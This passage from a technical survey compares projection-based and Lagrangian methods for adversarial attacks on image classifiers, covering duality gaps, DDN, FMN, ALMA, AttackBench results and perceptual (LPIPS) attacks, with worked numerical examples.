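For any λ of zero or more, the maximum over all δ of

G(δ) − λ(‖δ‖² − ε²)

is at least as high as the best gain within the budget. Every allowed perturbation has ‖δ‖² − ε² ≤ 0, so the second term can only add to its score. The lowest of these maxima over all λ is called the dual bound, and the duality gap is the difference between the dual bound and the best gain. In the linear example with a squared penalty, the best gain is 0.5, and λ = 25 gives a bound of 0.5, so the gap is zero.

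The Lagrangian and the constrained problem can have different solutions when the gain isn't concave. Suppose the gain depends only on the distance r from the original input and equals r⁴ up to r = 1, then stays at 1. This gain is nearly flat near the input and then rises steeply, much like the probability-based losses that Carlini and Wagner had trouble with. With a budget of 0.5, the best perturbation has r = 0.5 and a gain of 0.0625.

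No positive weight λ on r² gives this answer. In terms of u = r², the penalised score is u² − λu up to u = 1. This curves upwards, so its maximum is at one end of the range, at r = 0 if λ is above 1 and at r = 1, twice the budget, if λ is below 1. The two ends tie at λ = 1. The dual bound is 0.25, four times the largest gain the attacker can achieve within the budget.

The KKT conditions still hold at r = 0.5, with λ = 0.5. But at this λ, r = 0.5 is the lowest point of the penalised score, as the third column shows:

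| r | Gain | Gain − 0.5r² | Augmented Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.042 |
| 0.25 | 0.004 | −0.027 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | −0.063 | 0.063 |
| 0.75 | 0.316 | 0.035 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.219 |

Gradient ascent on the penalised score therefore moves away from the solution even with the correct λ. Updating λ during the run doesn't fix this, because small alternating updates of r and λ spiral outwards close to the solution.

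### How the augmented Lagrangian closes the gap

The last column of the table subtracts the augmented Lagrangian term from the previous section, with the constraint written as r² − 0.25 ≤ 0, a multiplier of 0.5 and a quadratic weight ρ of 3. For r² between 1/12 and 1, the score is

−0.5u² + 0.25u + 0.03125, where u = r².

This curves downwards and peaks at u = 0.25, where r = 0.5. The score is lower everywhere outside that range. The quadratic weight must exceed 2 to outweigh the upward curve of the gain.

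The attacker doesn't normally know the multiplier in advance, and learning it can require a larger ρ. With ρ = 3 and a multiplier that starts at zero, the two-loop algorithm cycles the multiplier through 0, 1.5 and 0.75 indefinitely. With ρ = 10, the first three rounds end at distances of about 0.559, 0.484 and 0.504.

Ramirez and colleagues explain why this works more generally. At a solution that satisfies certain second-order conditions, a large enough ρ gives the augmented objective the curvature needed for a local optimum, even if the ordinary Lagrangian lacks it. However, this local result doesn't rule out a better-scoring point elsewhere or determine how large ρ must be for a given network.

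### What projection guarantees

PGD works on this example. From any start other than r = 0, the gradient points outwards, and projection holds the perturbation at 0.5. Since the perturbation always stays within the budget, an attacker can also stop the attack at any time and use the result.

When PGD with an L2 budget converges to a point on the edge of the allowed set, the gradient g there points directly away from the original input. The KKT conditions then hold with λ = ‖g‖/(2ε), so we can compute the multiplier from g and ε even though PGD doesn't use one. This gives λ = 5/0.2 = 25 in the linear example and λ = 0.5/1 = 0.5 in the r⁴ example.

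But the KKT conditions also hold at poor local maxima, such as the worse of the two corners in the earlier example with 30δ_1δ_2, so the most PGD can guarantee is a local maximum. *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2021) points out that gradient methods are not guaranteed to find even a nearly optimal perturbation.

### A penalty large enough to make the problem concave

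Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, so probably no efficient algorithm can solve every case. They avoid this difficulty by replacing the prescribed budget with a fixed penalty that makes the attacker's problem easy.

The Lagrangian method requires a smooth loss. If the input gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance, the loss has upward curvature of at most M in any direction. Subtracting the penalty λ‖δ‖² adds downward curvature of 2λ. When 2λ exceeds M, the penalised objective is strongly concave, which means it curves downwards at some minimum rate in every direction. It has one maximum, which gradient ascent approaches quickly from any starting point.

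In the running example, the cross-entropy at distance s along the best direction is ln(1 + exp(5s − 1)). Its second derivative is at most 6.25, so any λ above 3.125 is enough to make the Lagrangian objective concave in s. At λ = 6.25, the solution has length 0.2 and just reaches the decision boundary.

Larger values of M restrict the method to very small perturbations. Multiplying the logits by ten does not move the boundary but raises M to 625, so λ must exceed 312.5. The attacker's best perturbation is then shorter than four millionths. Sinha and colleagues therefore claim guarantees only for small perturbations and call their method a heuristic for large ones.

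Within its range, the method gives something that an ordinary attack can't, an upper limit on the damage. For any λ, the average worst-case loss under a budget of ε for each input is at most

λε² + the average maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ‖δ‖².

In the running example with λ = 6.25, the penalised maximum is 0.443. This gives an upper bound on the worst case of 0.693 for ε = 0.2, which is exact, and 0.506 for ε = 0.1, where the true worst case is 0.474. We can compute the bound because strong concavity ensures that gradient ascent finds the penalised maximum to within a small numerical error.

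### A budget that holds on average

Sinha and colleagues also prove that the dual bound is exact, even for a loss that isn't concave, if the budget applies to the average squared distance over the whole data distribution. (Formally, the budget limits the Wasserstein distance, which here is the smallest average squared distance needed to turn one distribution into another.) The attacker can then perturb some inputs more than others, or split the probability of a single input between several perturbations.

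This explains the dual bound of 0.25 in the r⁴ example. An attacker who leaves the input unchanged three quarters of the time and moves it to r = 1 one quarter of the time has an average squared distance of 0.25, which is the square of the budget. The average gain is also 0.25. The dual bound is therefore exact for a more permissive problem, in which some perturbations may exceed ε. A guarantee for that problem also holds for the stricter one, but it may be pessimistic.

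Sinha and colleagues trained MNIST networks with smooth ELU units in place of ReLUs, using 15 gradient steps for each attack. At the main setting of λ, the penalised objective was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. When λ was halved, more than 10% of the images lacked this property. The trained network matched or outperformed networks trained on FGSM-style and projected attacks when perturbations were small, but did worse when they were large, especially in L∞.

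An L∞ penalty doesn't add curvature in every direction, so Sinha and colleagues used a proximal heuristic for that case, which lacks the guarantee. Their bound for unseen data is also limited in practice by an error term that they say can become prohibitively large for deep networks, and their plots of the bound omit that term. The bound for a given set of test images doesn't need it.

### The case against fixed penalties

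Ramirez and colleagues argue that researchers who have a definite limit to enforce should stop using fixed penalties. They object that searching for a weight takes effort and that the right weight may not exist. Their example is to minimise (1 + y²)cos x subject to (1 + y²)sin x ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2. For ε = 0.5, the solution is x = π/6 and y = 0. A weight below 1 leads to x = π/2, which violates the constraint, and a weight above 1 leads to x = 0, which stays well below the limit but gives a worse objective. The penalty fails here in the same way as in the r⁴ example.

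They also trained a linear classifier that had to assign at least 70% of its inputs to one class. Of 20 fixed penalty weights between 0 and 100, one gave a share of 76%, and the rest gave about 50% or about 100%. With a learned multiplier, the share was within a quarter of a percentage point of 70% for every multiplier step size from 0.00215 to 100. However, the multiplier update used the true share, while the penalty used a smooth substitute, so some of the advantage may come from this difference rather than from learning the multiplier.

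Several considerations limit how far the argument applies to attacks:

- Ramirez and colleagues accept that a constraint may be unsuitable when nobody can name a meaningful limit. Someone who wants the whole trade-off between loss and distance is in this position, though a fixed weight can still skip part of the trade-off, as it skips every distance between 0 and 1 in the r⁴ example.
- Sinha and colleagues chose a fixed penalty for the concavity it provides. A multiplier that falls during the run could lose this.
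- Repeating an attack on one image takes far less computation than retraining a network, so a search such as Carlini and Wagner's is more affordable than the searches Ramirez and colleagues criticise.
- Learned multipliers have problems of their own. Ordinary multiplier updates oscillate without converging on the cosine example, so Ramirez and colleagues had to add damping, which brings another setting to tune.

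Their argument also gives no reason to abandon projection in attacks. They rule it out for most constraints on a network's behaviour because the set of weights that satisfies such a constraint is rarely convex and has no practical projection. The perturbations within a norm budget, however, form a convex set that is practical to project onto.

### Learning a multiplier for accuracy on unperturbed inputs

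Multipliers can also control quantities other than perturbation size. Robey and colleagues train a network to minimise its worst-case loss subject to a limit on its loss on unperturbed inputs. Each round of their method has three parts:

1. Take several projected gradient steps on each perturbation, with random noise added.
2. Update the network's weights to lower the loss on perturbed inputs plus ν times the loss on unperturbed inputs.
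3. Raise ν if the unperturbed loss is above the limit, and lower it, but not below zero, if the loss is below the limit.

Projection enforces the perturbation budget, and the multiplier ν enforces the accuracy requirement. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a later account of the method, reports that in a CIFAR-10 run ν rises for several epochs until the network meets the requirement, then falls, which lets training concentrate on robustness.

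Robey and colleagues prove that the duality gap is small here, although the loss isn't convex in the weights. The proof assumes a family of networks rich enough that, for any two of them, some network in the family closely approximates the average of their outputs. If the loss is convex in a network's outputs, this makes the problem almost convex. The rest of the bound is statistical error, which shrinks as the training set grows. This argument doesn't apply to an attacker, who searches only over the coordinates of one input while the network stays fixed. The theorem also assumes the worst-case loss is known exactly, but the algorithm can only approximate it.

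The table compares learned and fixed values of ν on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Training | Unperturbed | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD training | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| Learned ν, loss limit 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| Learned ν, loss limit 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| Learned ν, loss limit 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| Fixed ν = 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| Fixed ν = 0.5 | 86.5% | 46.8% |
| Fixed ν = 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

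Robey and colleagues conclude that their method's robustness depends on updating ν, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. A fixed ν of 0.1 beat the learned version with a limit of 0.5 on both measures, and robustness was still rising as the fixed ν fell to 0.1, the smallest value they tried. A smaller fixed ν might also have reached 51.7%. The clearer benefit of updating ν is that a user can set the acceptable loss directly.

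### Meeting the budget without projection

Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019), in *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning*, use multipliers for the perturbation budget itself. Each training image i keeps its own perturbation δ_i and multiplier λ_i from one epoch to the next. The updates are roughly

λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + α(‖δ_i‖∞ − ε)), then δ_i ← δ_i + α(g_i − Cλ_i sign(δ_i)),

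where g_i is the input gradient, α is a step size and C is a scaling constant. The first update is the multiplier rule from the previous section. Training takes little computation because the perturbations improve gradually along with the network, without a new multi-step attack at every weight update.

Esfandiari and colleagues prove that the perturbations meet the budget in the limit if the loss is convex in the weights and strictly concave in the perturbation. They acknowledge that neural networks violate these assumptions. The practical updates also depart from the theory because sign(δ_i) is the gradient of the L1 norm, while the multiplier responds to the L∞ norm.

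In a CIFAR-10 run with ε = 0.03, some perturbations exceeded the budget during training, but most ended within it. For one image, the multiplier fell from 1 to zero by about epoch 180, and the perturbation settled at a size of 0.026. A zero multiplier inside the budget fits the KKT conditions, but it doesn't prove that the attack found a maximum. The perturbation may have stopped moving only because the step size shrinks throughout training. The printed rule would reduce the step size to about a ten-millionth of its starting value by epoch 180.

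For their comparisons with other defences, Esfandiari and colleagues restored projection to keep every perturbation within the budget. That version had 45.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 44.3% for a similar method without multipliers and 44.9% for training against seven-step PGD. Combining multipliers with projection therefore gave a modest gain, but these results don't show how well multipliers would work without projection.

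## Projection and Lagrangian methods compared on standard norms

PGD projects onto a set whose size the user fixes in advance. A projection attack can instead adjust the size as it runs to find the smallest set that still contains a misclassified input. This solves the minimum-norm problem, and the user doesn't have to choose a Lagrangian weight.

### DDN: a radius that shrinks after each success

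Rony and colleagues built DDN (decoupled direction and norm) this way for L2. The attack keeps a perturbation δ and a radius ε, and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the input gradient of cross-entropy at the current point and scale it to length 1.
2. Add a step of size α in that direction to δ.
3. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the current point already fools the model, and by 1 + γ if it doesn't.
4. Rescale δ to length ε, which puts it on a sphere around the original input.
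5. Clip the pixels to their valid range and round them to values that an image file can store.

The result is the shortest perturbation that fooled the model at any iteration. Only the model's prediction changes the radius, so it doesn't matter that cross-entropy has no upper limit. Step 1 removes the large variations in gradient length.

In the running example, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.2, and the gradient always points in the best direction. The table shows a run with γ = 0.1 and an initial radius of 0.3, leaving out the rounding.

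| Step | Radius | Margin | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.330 | −0.65 | yes |
| 2 | 0.297 | −0.49 | yes |
| 3 | 0.267 | −0.34 | yes |
| 4 | 0.241 | −0.20 | yes |
| 5 | 0.217 | −0.08 | yes |
| 6 | 0.195 | 0.03 | no |
| 7 | 0.214 | −0.07 | yes |
| 8 | 0.193 | 0.04 | no |
| 9 | 0.212 | −0.06 | yes |

From step 5 on, successes and failures alternate. Each pair multiplies the radius by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, so the successful radii slowly decrease to about 0.202. In a real network, the gradient steps also change the direction of δ, so the attack moves along the decision boundary towards closer points.

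Rony and colleagues used γ = 0.05 and an initial radius of 1. In 100 steps, the radius can fall to about 0.006, small enough to find an error that requires changing only one pixel value by 1/255.

### FMN: the same idea for other norms

Rescaling a perturbation to a sphere doesn't work for every norm. It can't change the L0 size, for example, because multiplying by a constant leaves the number of changed coordinates the same. To address this, Pintor and colleagues introduced FMN in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. FMN projects onto the whole ball of radius ε and leaves perturbations already inside it unchanged. The same algorithm works for L0, L1, L2 and L∞, using the appropriate projection for each.

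FMN also estimates its own starting radius. Until it finds an error, it sets

ε = ‖δ‖ + margin / ‖g‖_q,

where g is the gradient of the margin and ‖·‖_q is the dual norm. This is the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, which is exact in the running example.

The drawback of an exact estimate is that it puts the perturbation on the boundary with a margin of zero, which is not yet an error, and the next estimate returns the same radius. *HO-FMN* (2024), a later paper on tuning the attack's settings, instead describes FMN as starting with an infinite radius, so the first steps can cross the boundary freely.

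Once FMN has found an adversarial example, it multiplies the radius by 1 − γ to shrink it or 1 + γ to grow it, as DDN does, but when shrinking it also caps the radius at the smallest adversarial distance found so far. FMN also lowers γ along a cosine curve during the run, from 0.05 or 0.3 to 0.0001 in the original experiments. The swings across the boundary therefore die out, whereas with DDN's fixed γ they stay the same relative size.

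FMN uses the difference between logits as its loss instead of cross-entropy. It scales the gradient to an L2 length of 1 before each step, even for L∞, where PGD normally uses the gradient's sign. A step of that length changes each pixel very little, so Pintor and colleagues needed initial step sizes of 10 to 1,000 for L∞. FMN also projects first and then clips to the pixel range, which Croce and Hein showed can leave part of the radius unused for L1.

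### ALMA: a multiplier on misclassification

ALMA, the augmented Lagrangian attack of Rony and colleagues, has no radius. It minimises distance plus a term for the misclassification constraint. Let h be the DLR loss with its sign reversed, so that h is positive while the model is right and never exceeds 1. The extra term is

P(h) = μh + μρh² + ρ²h³/6 if h ≥ 0, and P(h) = μh/(1 − ρh) if h < 0,

where μ is the multiplier and ρ controls how steeply the term rises. The slope of P at the current h gives the new multiplier. With μ = ρ = 1, the slope is 2.125 at h = 0.5 and 0.44 at h = −0.5. The standard augmented Lagrangian term has a slope of only 1.5 at h = 0.5. Rony and colleagues found that with this slower response, μ rises too little at each step for the attack to find an error. ALMA then has to raise ρ, which helps it find one but generally makes the final perturbation longer.

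Updating μ at every step made it spike, and each spike lengthened the perturbation. ALMA therefore smooths the update. In runs of 1,000 steps it uses

μ ← 0.9μ + 0.1P′(h),

so the multiplier in the example rises from 1 to 1.11 instead of 2.125. On one MNIST digit, smoothing reduced the final L2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71. In runs of 100 steps, the old and new values have equal weight. Every ten steps, ALMA also multiplies ρ by 1.2 if it has found no error so far and h has fallen by less than 5%.

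ALMA sets the step size for each input so that the first step covers a fixed distance, 0.1 for L2 and 0.5 for L1. It keeps that step size until it finds an error, then shrinks it exponentially to a hundredth of its initial value by the end of the run. If the first error comes at step 200 of 1,000, the step size is a tenth of its initial value at step 600.

### Comparisons with the Carlini-Wagner attack

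Rony and colleagues first compared DDN with the Carlini-Wagner attack on three normally trained networks, using 1,000 images from each dataset. The full Carlini-Wagner attack tried nine values of c with up to 10,000 steps each, while the short version tried one value with up to 100 steps.

| Dataset | Attack | Average gradients | Success rate | Median L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner, full | 54,007 | 100% | 1.412 |
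| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner, short | 100 | 99.4% | 1.641 |
| MNIST | DDN | 100 | 100% | 1.451 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, full | 36,009 | 100% | 0.145 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, short | 91 | 99.8% | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 100 | 100% | 0.133 |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner, full | 21,309 | 100% | 0.398 |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner, short | 48 | 100% | 0.959 |
| ImageNet | DDN | 100 | 99.6% | 0.323 |

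With 100 gradients, DDN came within 3% of the full Carlini-Wagner attack's median on MNIST and beat it on the other two datasets. The short version of Carlini-Wagner did worse on all three datasets, even though Rony and colleagues tuned its c and learning rate for each one and used the same DDN settings for all of them. On ImageNet, DDN took about ten minutes for 1,000 images, while the full attack took more than 35 hours.

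On ImageNet, DeepFool, which repeatedly steps to a linear estimate of the boundary, found smaller perturbations than either of these attacks. Its median was 0.266 with 41 gradients, though it failed on 1.5% of the images. DDN's perturbations may have been larger partly because it rounded pixel values at every step.

Different attacks also fail on different inputs. On the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against L∞ perturbations, accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.5 was 73.0% under Carlini-Wagner and 69.9% under DDN with 1,000 steps. Taking the smallest perturbation that these two attacks and DeepFool found for each input reduced accuracy to 67.3%.

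Pintor and colleagues compared FMN, DDN and Carlini-Wagner, giving each about 1,000 queries to the model. They ran every attack with several settings and kept the best result for each image. On the same MNIST network, the median L2 distances were 1.23 for FMN, 1.71 for DDN and 4.22 for Carlini-Wagner. On the matching CIFAR-10 network, they were much closer, at 0.61, 0.64 and 0.67. Carlini-Wagner was at a disadvantage in this test because it had at most 250 steps for each value of c.

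With the same settings for every image, the CIFAR-10 medians were 0.67 for FMN, 0.66 for DDN and 0.86 for Carlini-Wagner. The projection attacks therefore depended less on tuning for each image, as expected if the best c varies widely between images.

The ALMA experiments allowed Carlini-Wagner more computation, with up to 1,000 steps for each of nine values of c. DDN, FMN and ALMA used 1,000 gradients. The experiments covered four networks for MNIST, three for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, some trained normally and others adversarially. The table shows the median L2 distance, with the success rate in brackets, and both are geometric means over the networks.

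| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | none (40.2%) | 0.40 (100%) | 0.57 (99.8%) |
| DDN | 1.61 (99.8%) | 0.42 (100%) | 0.50 (99.9%) |
| FMN | 1.77 (96.0%) | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.36 (99.6%) |
| ALMA | 1.61 (100%) | 0.38 (100%) | 0.35 (100%) |

Carlini-Wagner used between 7,246 and 8,643 gradients on average. Giving it ten times as many steps left its CIFAR-10 and ImageNet medians unchanged. Its low MNIST success rate of 40.2% results from how the rates were averaged across four networks. It succeeded on nearly every image for three of them, but on only 2.6% for the fourth, which was trained to make its robustness provable.

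ALMA's main advantage in these tests is reliability. On that fourth network it succeeded on every image, compared with 99.3% for DDN and 89.1% for FMN. However, its median distance there was 1.26, larger than DDN's 0.97.

On ImageNet, FMN had a smaller median L1 distance than ALMA (7.58 against 12.10), but it failed on about 6% of images, while ALMA failed on none. These failures don't artificially lower FMN's median, because the median is the distance at which accuracy falls to 50%. An evaluator could therefore reasonably run both attacks.

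### AttackBench

Each of these papers used its own networks, settings and amount of computation. Cinà and colleagues designed AttackBench to remove those differences. It tests 102 attack implementations, taken from six software libraries and the original authors' code, on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. Each implementation runs with its default settings. Of the CIFAR-10 networks, one is undefended, one has a provable defence, two use forms of adversarial training, and one has a defence that obscures its gradients.

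Every attack can use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, or about 1,000 gradient steps. AttackBench counts the passes itself and returns zero gradients once an attack reaches the limit. It scores the best perturbation the attack found, even if the attack would have returned a later, worse one.

AttackBench includes fixed-budget attacks in the same ranking by searching over ε. It runs each attack at a starting budget, then doubles the budget after a failure or halves it after a success until it has one budget that fails and one that succeeds. It then narrows the gap between them by binary search. It allows ten runs, which share the 2,000 passes.

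The score, called optimality, compares an attack's curve of robust accuracy against ε with the curve from taking the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image:

optimality = (aε₀ − A) / (aε₀ − A*),

where a is accuracy without an attack, ε₀ is the budget at which the combined attacks reduce accuracy to zero, and A and A* are the areas under the two curves up to ε₀. Suppose that a model classifies three images correctly, and that the smallest known distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. An attack finds distances of 0.1 and 0.25 and fails on the third image. Its area is (0.1 + 0.25 + 0.3)/3 = 0.217, and the best area is 0.2. The score is therefore 0.083/0.1, or 83%.

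The most robust image determines ε₀, and a larger ε₀ brings the scores closer together. For example, if an attack's area is 0.22 and the best area is 0.2, the attack scores 80% with ε₀ = 0.3 but 98% with ε₀ = 1.2. The importance of a two-point gap can therefore vary greatly between networks.

The table compares the best projection attack with the best attack that updates a multiplier, with results averaged over the five CIFAR-10 networks. PDPGD is the proximal attack of Matyasko and Chau, and PDGD is their version with ordinary gradient steps.

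| Norm | Projection | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | FMN, 85.3% | PDPGD, 39.3% |
| L1 | Auto-PGD, 90.9% | PDPGD, 93.2% |
| L2 | DDN and Auto-PGD, both 92.9% | PDGD, 91.7% |
| L∞ | targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6% | PDPGD, 90.8% |

Projection methods clearly lead for L0 and L∞, but the two approaches are close for L1 and L2. On ImageNet, Auto-PGD led PDPGD by about one point for both L1 and L∞. Carlini-Wagner is not among the top five for any norm, but its best L2 implementation scored 96.0% on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, two points below DDN, so a long search over c was unnecessary there.

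ALMA did much worse than its original results suggest. For L2, it tied for first place on the undefended CIFAR-10 network with 98.9% and came first on one adversarially trained network with 98.4%. But it scored 62.5% on the other adversarially trained network and 37.6% on the one that obscures its gradients, where DDN scored 83.2% and Auto-PGD up to 95.8%. ALMA fooled every network on every image, so its low scores were due to the size of its perturbations. FAB, which relies on linear estimates of the boundary, scored only 1.4% on the network with obscured gradients.

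### How much depends on the implementation

Two implementations of the same attack can differ more in score than two different attacks do. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, L2 PGD scored 94.9% in the TorchAttacks library and 29.4% in AdvLib. On the undefended network, FMN's original code scored 97.6% for L2, while the Foolbox version scored 66.2%.

Cinà and colleagues traced some of these gaps to specific implementation choices. One library's L1 version of Auto-PGD scored about 26%, compared with 90.9% for the original, because it made five random starts by default instead of one and ran out of passes before trying smaller budgets. They also found bugs, including crashes and an out-of-range index.

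On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD scored 36.2% for L2 and 39.1% for L∞, while AdvLib's version scored 95.9% and 97.0%. The original used cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used DLR, but this may not explain the whole gap, because the two versions were within about three points of each other for L2 on four of the five CIFAR-10 networks. AdvLib is also the only library that can give each image in a batch its own budget, which could help in the search over ε.

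Developers of DDN, FMN, ALMA and sigma-zero helped create AttackBench, so they had an interest in the ranking. ALMA scored low and Auto-PGD and PDPGD did well, which is evidence against favouritism. However, using default settings still favours attacks whose defaults happen to suit a limit of 1,000 steps.

### Sigma-zero and sparse perturbations

The clearest winner in AttackBench is sigma-zero, an L0 attack from 2024. It scored 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. FMN was second on CIFAR-10, 13 percentage points behind.

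The number of changed coordinates has no useful gradient, so sigma-zero adds a smooth substitute to its misclassification loss:

the sum over i of δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ).

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.1 counts as 0.91, a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09, and an unchanged coordinate counts as zero. After each step, the attack also sets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold rises when the model is wrong and falls when it is right, much as DDN adjusts its radius after success or failure. Sigma-zero combines a weighted size term with a form of projection, and the AttackBench result doesn't show how much each part contributes.

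Later work has put more effort into tuning attacks (*HO-FMN*) and selecting sets of them (Scionis et al., 2026).

### Extra terms in the loss at a fixed budget

Some fixed-budget attacks keep projection and change the loss. GAMA, which Sriramanan and colleagues proposed in 2020, maximises the margin loss plus

λ‖p(x + δ) − p(x)‖²,

where p is the model's list of class probabilities. The term rewards any large change in the output, which can give the attack a useful direction when the margin's gradient is a poor guide. The weight λ falls to zero during the run, so the last steps maximise the margin loss alone. The attack also needs a random start for the term to have any effect on the first step, because the term's gradient is zero at δ = 0.

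GAMA enforces the budget ε by projection. Its formula resembles a Lagrangian, but λ weights a term that measures the change in the model's output, not the size of the perturbation, so λ is not a multiplier on the budget. Any gain over PGD with a plain margin loss must therefore come from the loss.

Constrained Gradient Descent (Lin et al., 2022) puts the budget into the loss by penalising perturbations that leave the allowed set, instead of clipping them after each step. The penalty needs a suitable weight. In the running example, suppose the attack minimises the margin plus c times the amount by which each coordinate exceeds ε. The margin changes at a rate of 3 for the first coordinate and 4 for the second. With c = 5, both coordinates stop at the limit, which is the correct solution. With c = 3.5, the second coordinate keeps going until it reaches the end of the pixel range.

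Constrained Gradient Descent also uses a new misclassification loss, so a fair test of its constraint handling has to give PGD the same loss.

The available evidence suggests that, at a fixed budget, attacks gain more from changing the loss than from replacing projection. When Croce and Hein switched fixed-step PGD from cross-entropy to the margin loss and kept the projection unchanged, average robust accuracy fell by 4.4 points. No comparison on standard norms shows a similar gain from replacing projection alone. In AttackBench, PDPGD, which uses a multiplier, scored below Auto-PGD, which uses projection, for L∞ on both datasets, but the two attacks also differ in other ways.

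Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with PGD at fixed budgets on two undefended ImageNet networks. FMN's success rate was 7 to 9.4 percentage points higher for L1 and 4 to 5 points higher for L2. For L∞ it was 4.2 points higher on one network and equal on the other. Both attacks use projection, so these results aren't evidence in favour of Lagrangian methods. The L∞ budget was only 0.0004, about a tenth of the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store.

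### The cost of a full robustness curve

One minimum-norm run can take more or less computation than a series of fixed-budget runs, depending on the number of budgets, the length of each run and how the evaluator organises the runs.

If a minimum-norm run takes T gradients per image and a fixed-budget run takes N, testing K budgets separately takes up to K × N gradients per image. The minimum-norm run therefore takes fewer gradients when K exceeds T/N, which is more than ten budgets for T = 1,000 and N = 100.

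An evaluator can reduce the number of runs by using binary search to find the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each image. This works because a perturbation that succeeds at one budget is also allowed at every larger one. With K budgets, there are K + 1 possible answers, including "none", so the search needs about log₂(K + 1) runs per image.

| Budgets on the curve | Gradients, separate runs | Gradients, binary search | Gradients, one minimum-norm run |
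|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 1,500 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 1,023 | 102,300 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With binary search, repeated 100-step runs take fewer steps in total than a 1,000-step minimum-norm run for any curve with fewer than 512 budgets. AttackBench found that, with this approach, Auto-PGD matched DDN's score of 92.9% on CIFAR-10 with L2, using an average of 755 gradients to DDN's 998. However, Auto-PGD took two and a half times as long. In a similar L1 comparison, Cinà and colleagues attribute its longer runtime to its original code and the search over ε.

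The comparison changes if each fixed-budget run needs more steps or has to target several classes. In the ALMA experiments, targeted Auto-PGD with binary search had a median L2 distance of 0.38 on CIFAR-10, the same as ALMA's, but used 5,321 gradients compared with ALMA's 1,000. On ImageNet it used 6,068 gradients and was slightly better, at 0.34 compared with 0.35. On MNIST it used 12,253 gradients and was much worse, at 2.52 compared with 1.61.

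The comparison also changes if a short minimum-norm run is good enough. On the three normally trained networks, DDN's median with 100 gradients was within about 1.2% of its median with 1,000. A 100-gradient run produces the whole curve with no more gradients than one 100-step PGD run. Networks that are harder to attack need the longer run. On the MNIST network with provable robustness, ALMA's median was 4.96 after 100 steps and 1.26 after 1,000, so the shorter run would have made the network look almost four times as robust.

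For a single budget, a fixed-budget attack can also stop as soon as the model makes an error, while a minimum-norm attack has to keep looking for a smaller perturbation. On a weak model, where most images are misclassified within a few steps, stopping early reduces the average number of steps far below N.

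## Constraints that have no simple projection

For the standard norms, projection takes far less time than computing a gradient. For a general distance d, the attacker has to find the nearest allowed input by solving

minimise ‖x′ − z‖₂ over x′, subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where z is the point that the gradient step has reached. If a neural network computes d, every evaluation takes a pass through that network, and the allowed set is generally not convex. If d is a transport cost, even checking whether one input is allowed requires an optimisation. If there are several rules, a correction for one can break another. A Lagrangian attack avoids this problem because it needs only the value and gradient of the distance.

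### A distance computed by a network

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two images inside a trained image network. It passes both through the network, normalises the activations in several layers, joins them into one long list φ(x) for each image, and takes the Euclidean distance between the lists:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS as a stand-in for human perception. To test this, they showed people an original image and a perturbed one for a second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the mean LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, correlated at 0.94 with how often people saw a difference.

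The network that computes φ can be the classifier under attack or a separate one. Laidlaw and colleagues mostly use AlexNet for evaluation, so that every classifier is tested under the same distance measure.

### The projected attack

Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) replaces both the loss and φ with linear approximations at the current point. Let g be the input gradient of the loss, and let J be the Jacobian of φ, the matrix that gives the rate of change of each activation with respect to each pixel value. The best step s of perceptual size η then solves

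maximise g·s subject to ‖Js‖₂ ≤ η,

and the solution is (JᵀJ)⁻¹g, rescaled so that ‖Js‖₂ = η.

In the running example, the margin is 1 + 3δ_1 − 4δ_2. Suppose changes to the second coordinate count double in the distance, so φ changes by (δ_1, 2δ_2). With g = (−3, 4), the formula gives a step in the direction (−3, 1), mostly along the first coordinate, which counts less in the distance. At η = 0.1, this step lowers the margin by 0.361. A step of the same perceptual size along g would lower it by 0.293.

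For a CIFAR-10 image, JᵀJ has more than nine million entries, and inverting it at every step would take too long. PPGD instead uses five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which only requires multiplying JᵀJ by vectors. Each multiplication takes one forward and one backward pass.

If the step ends outside the budget, PPGD projects approximately. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two ways:

- **Bisection** moves back along the straight line to the original image, halving the interval ten times to find where the line crosses the budget.
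- **Newton's method** treats the distance as locally linear and makes the smallest L2 correction that should bring it just inside the budget. It usually needs two or three rounds.

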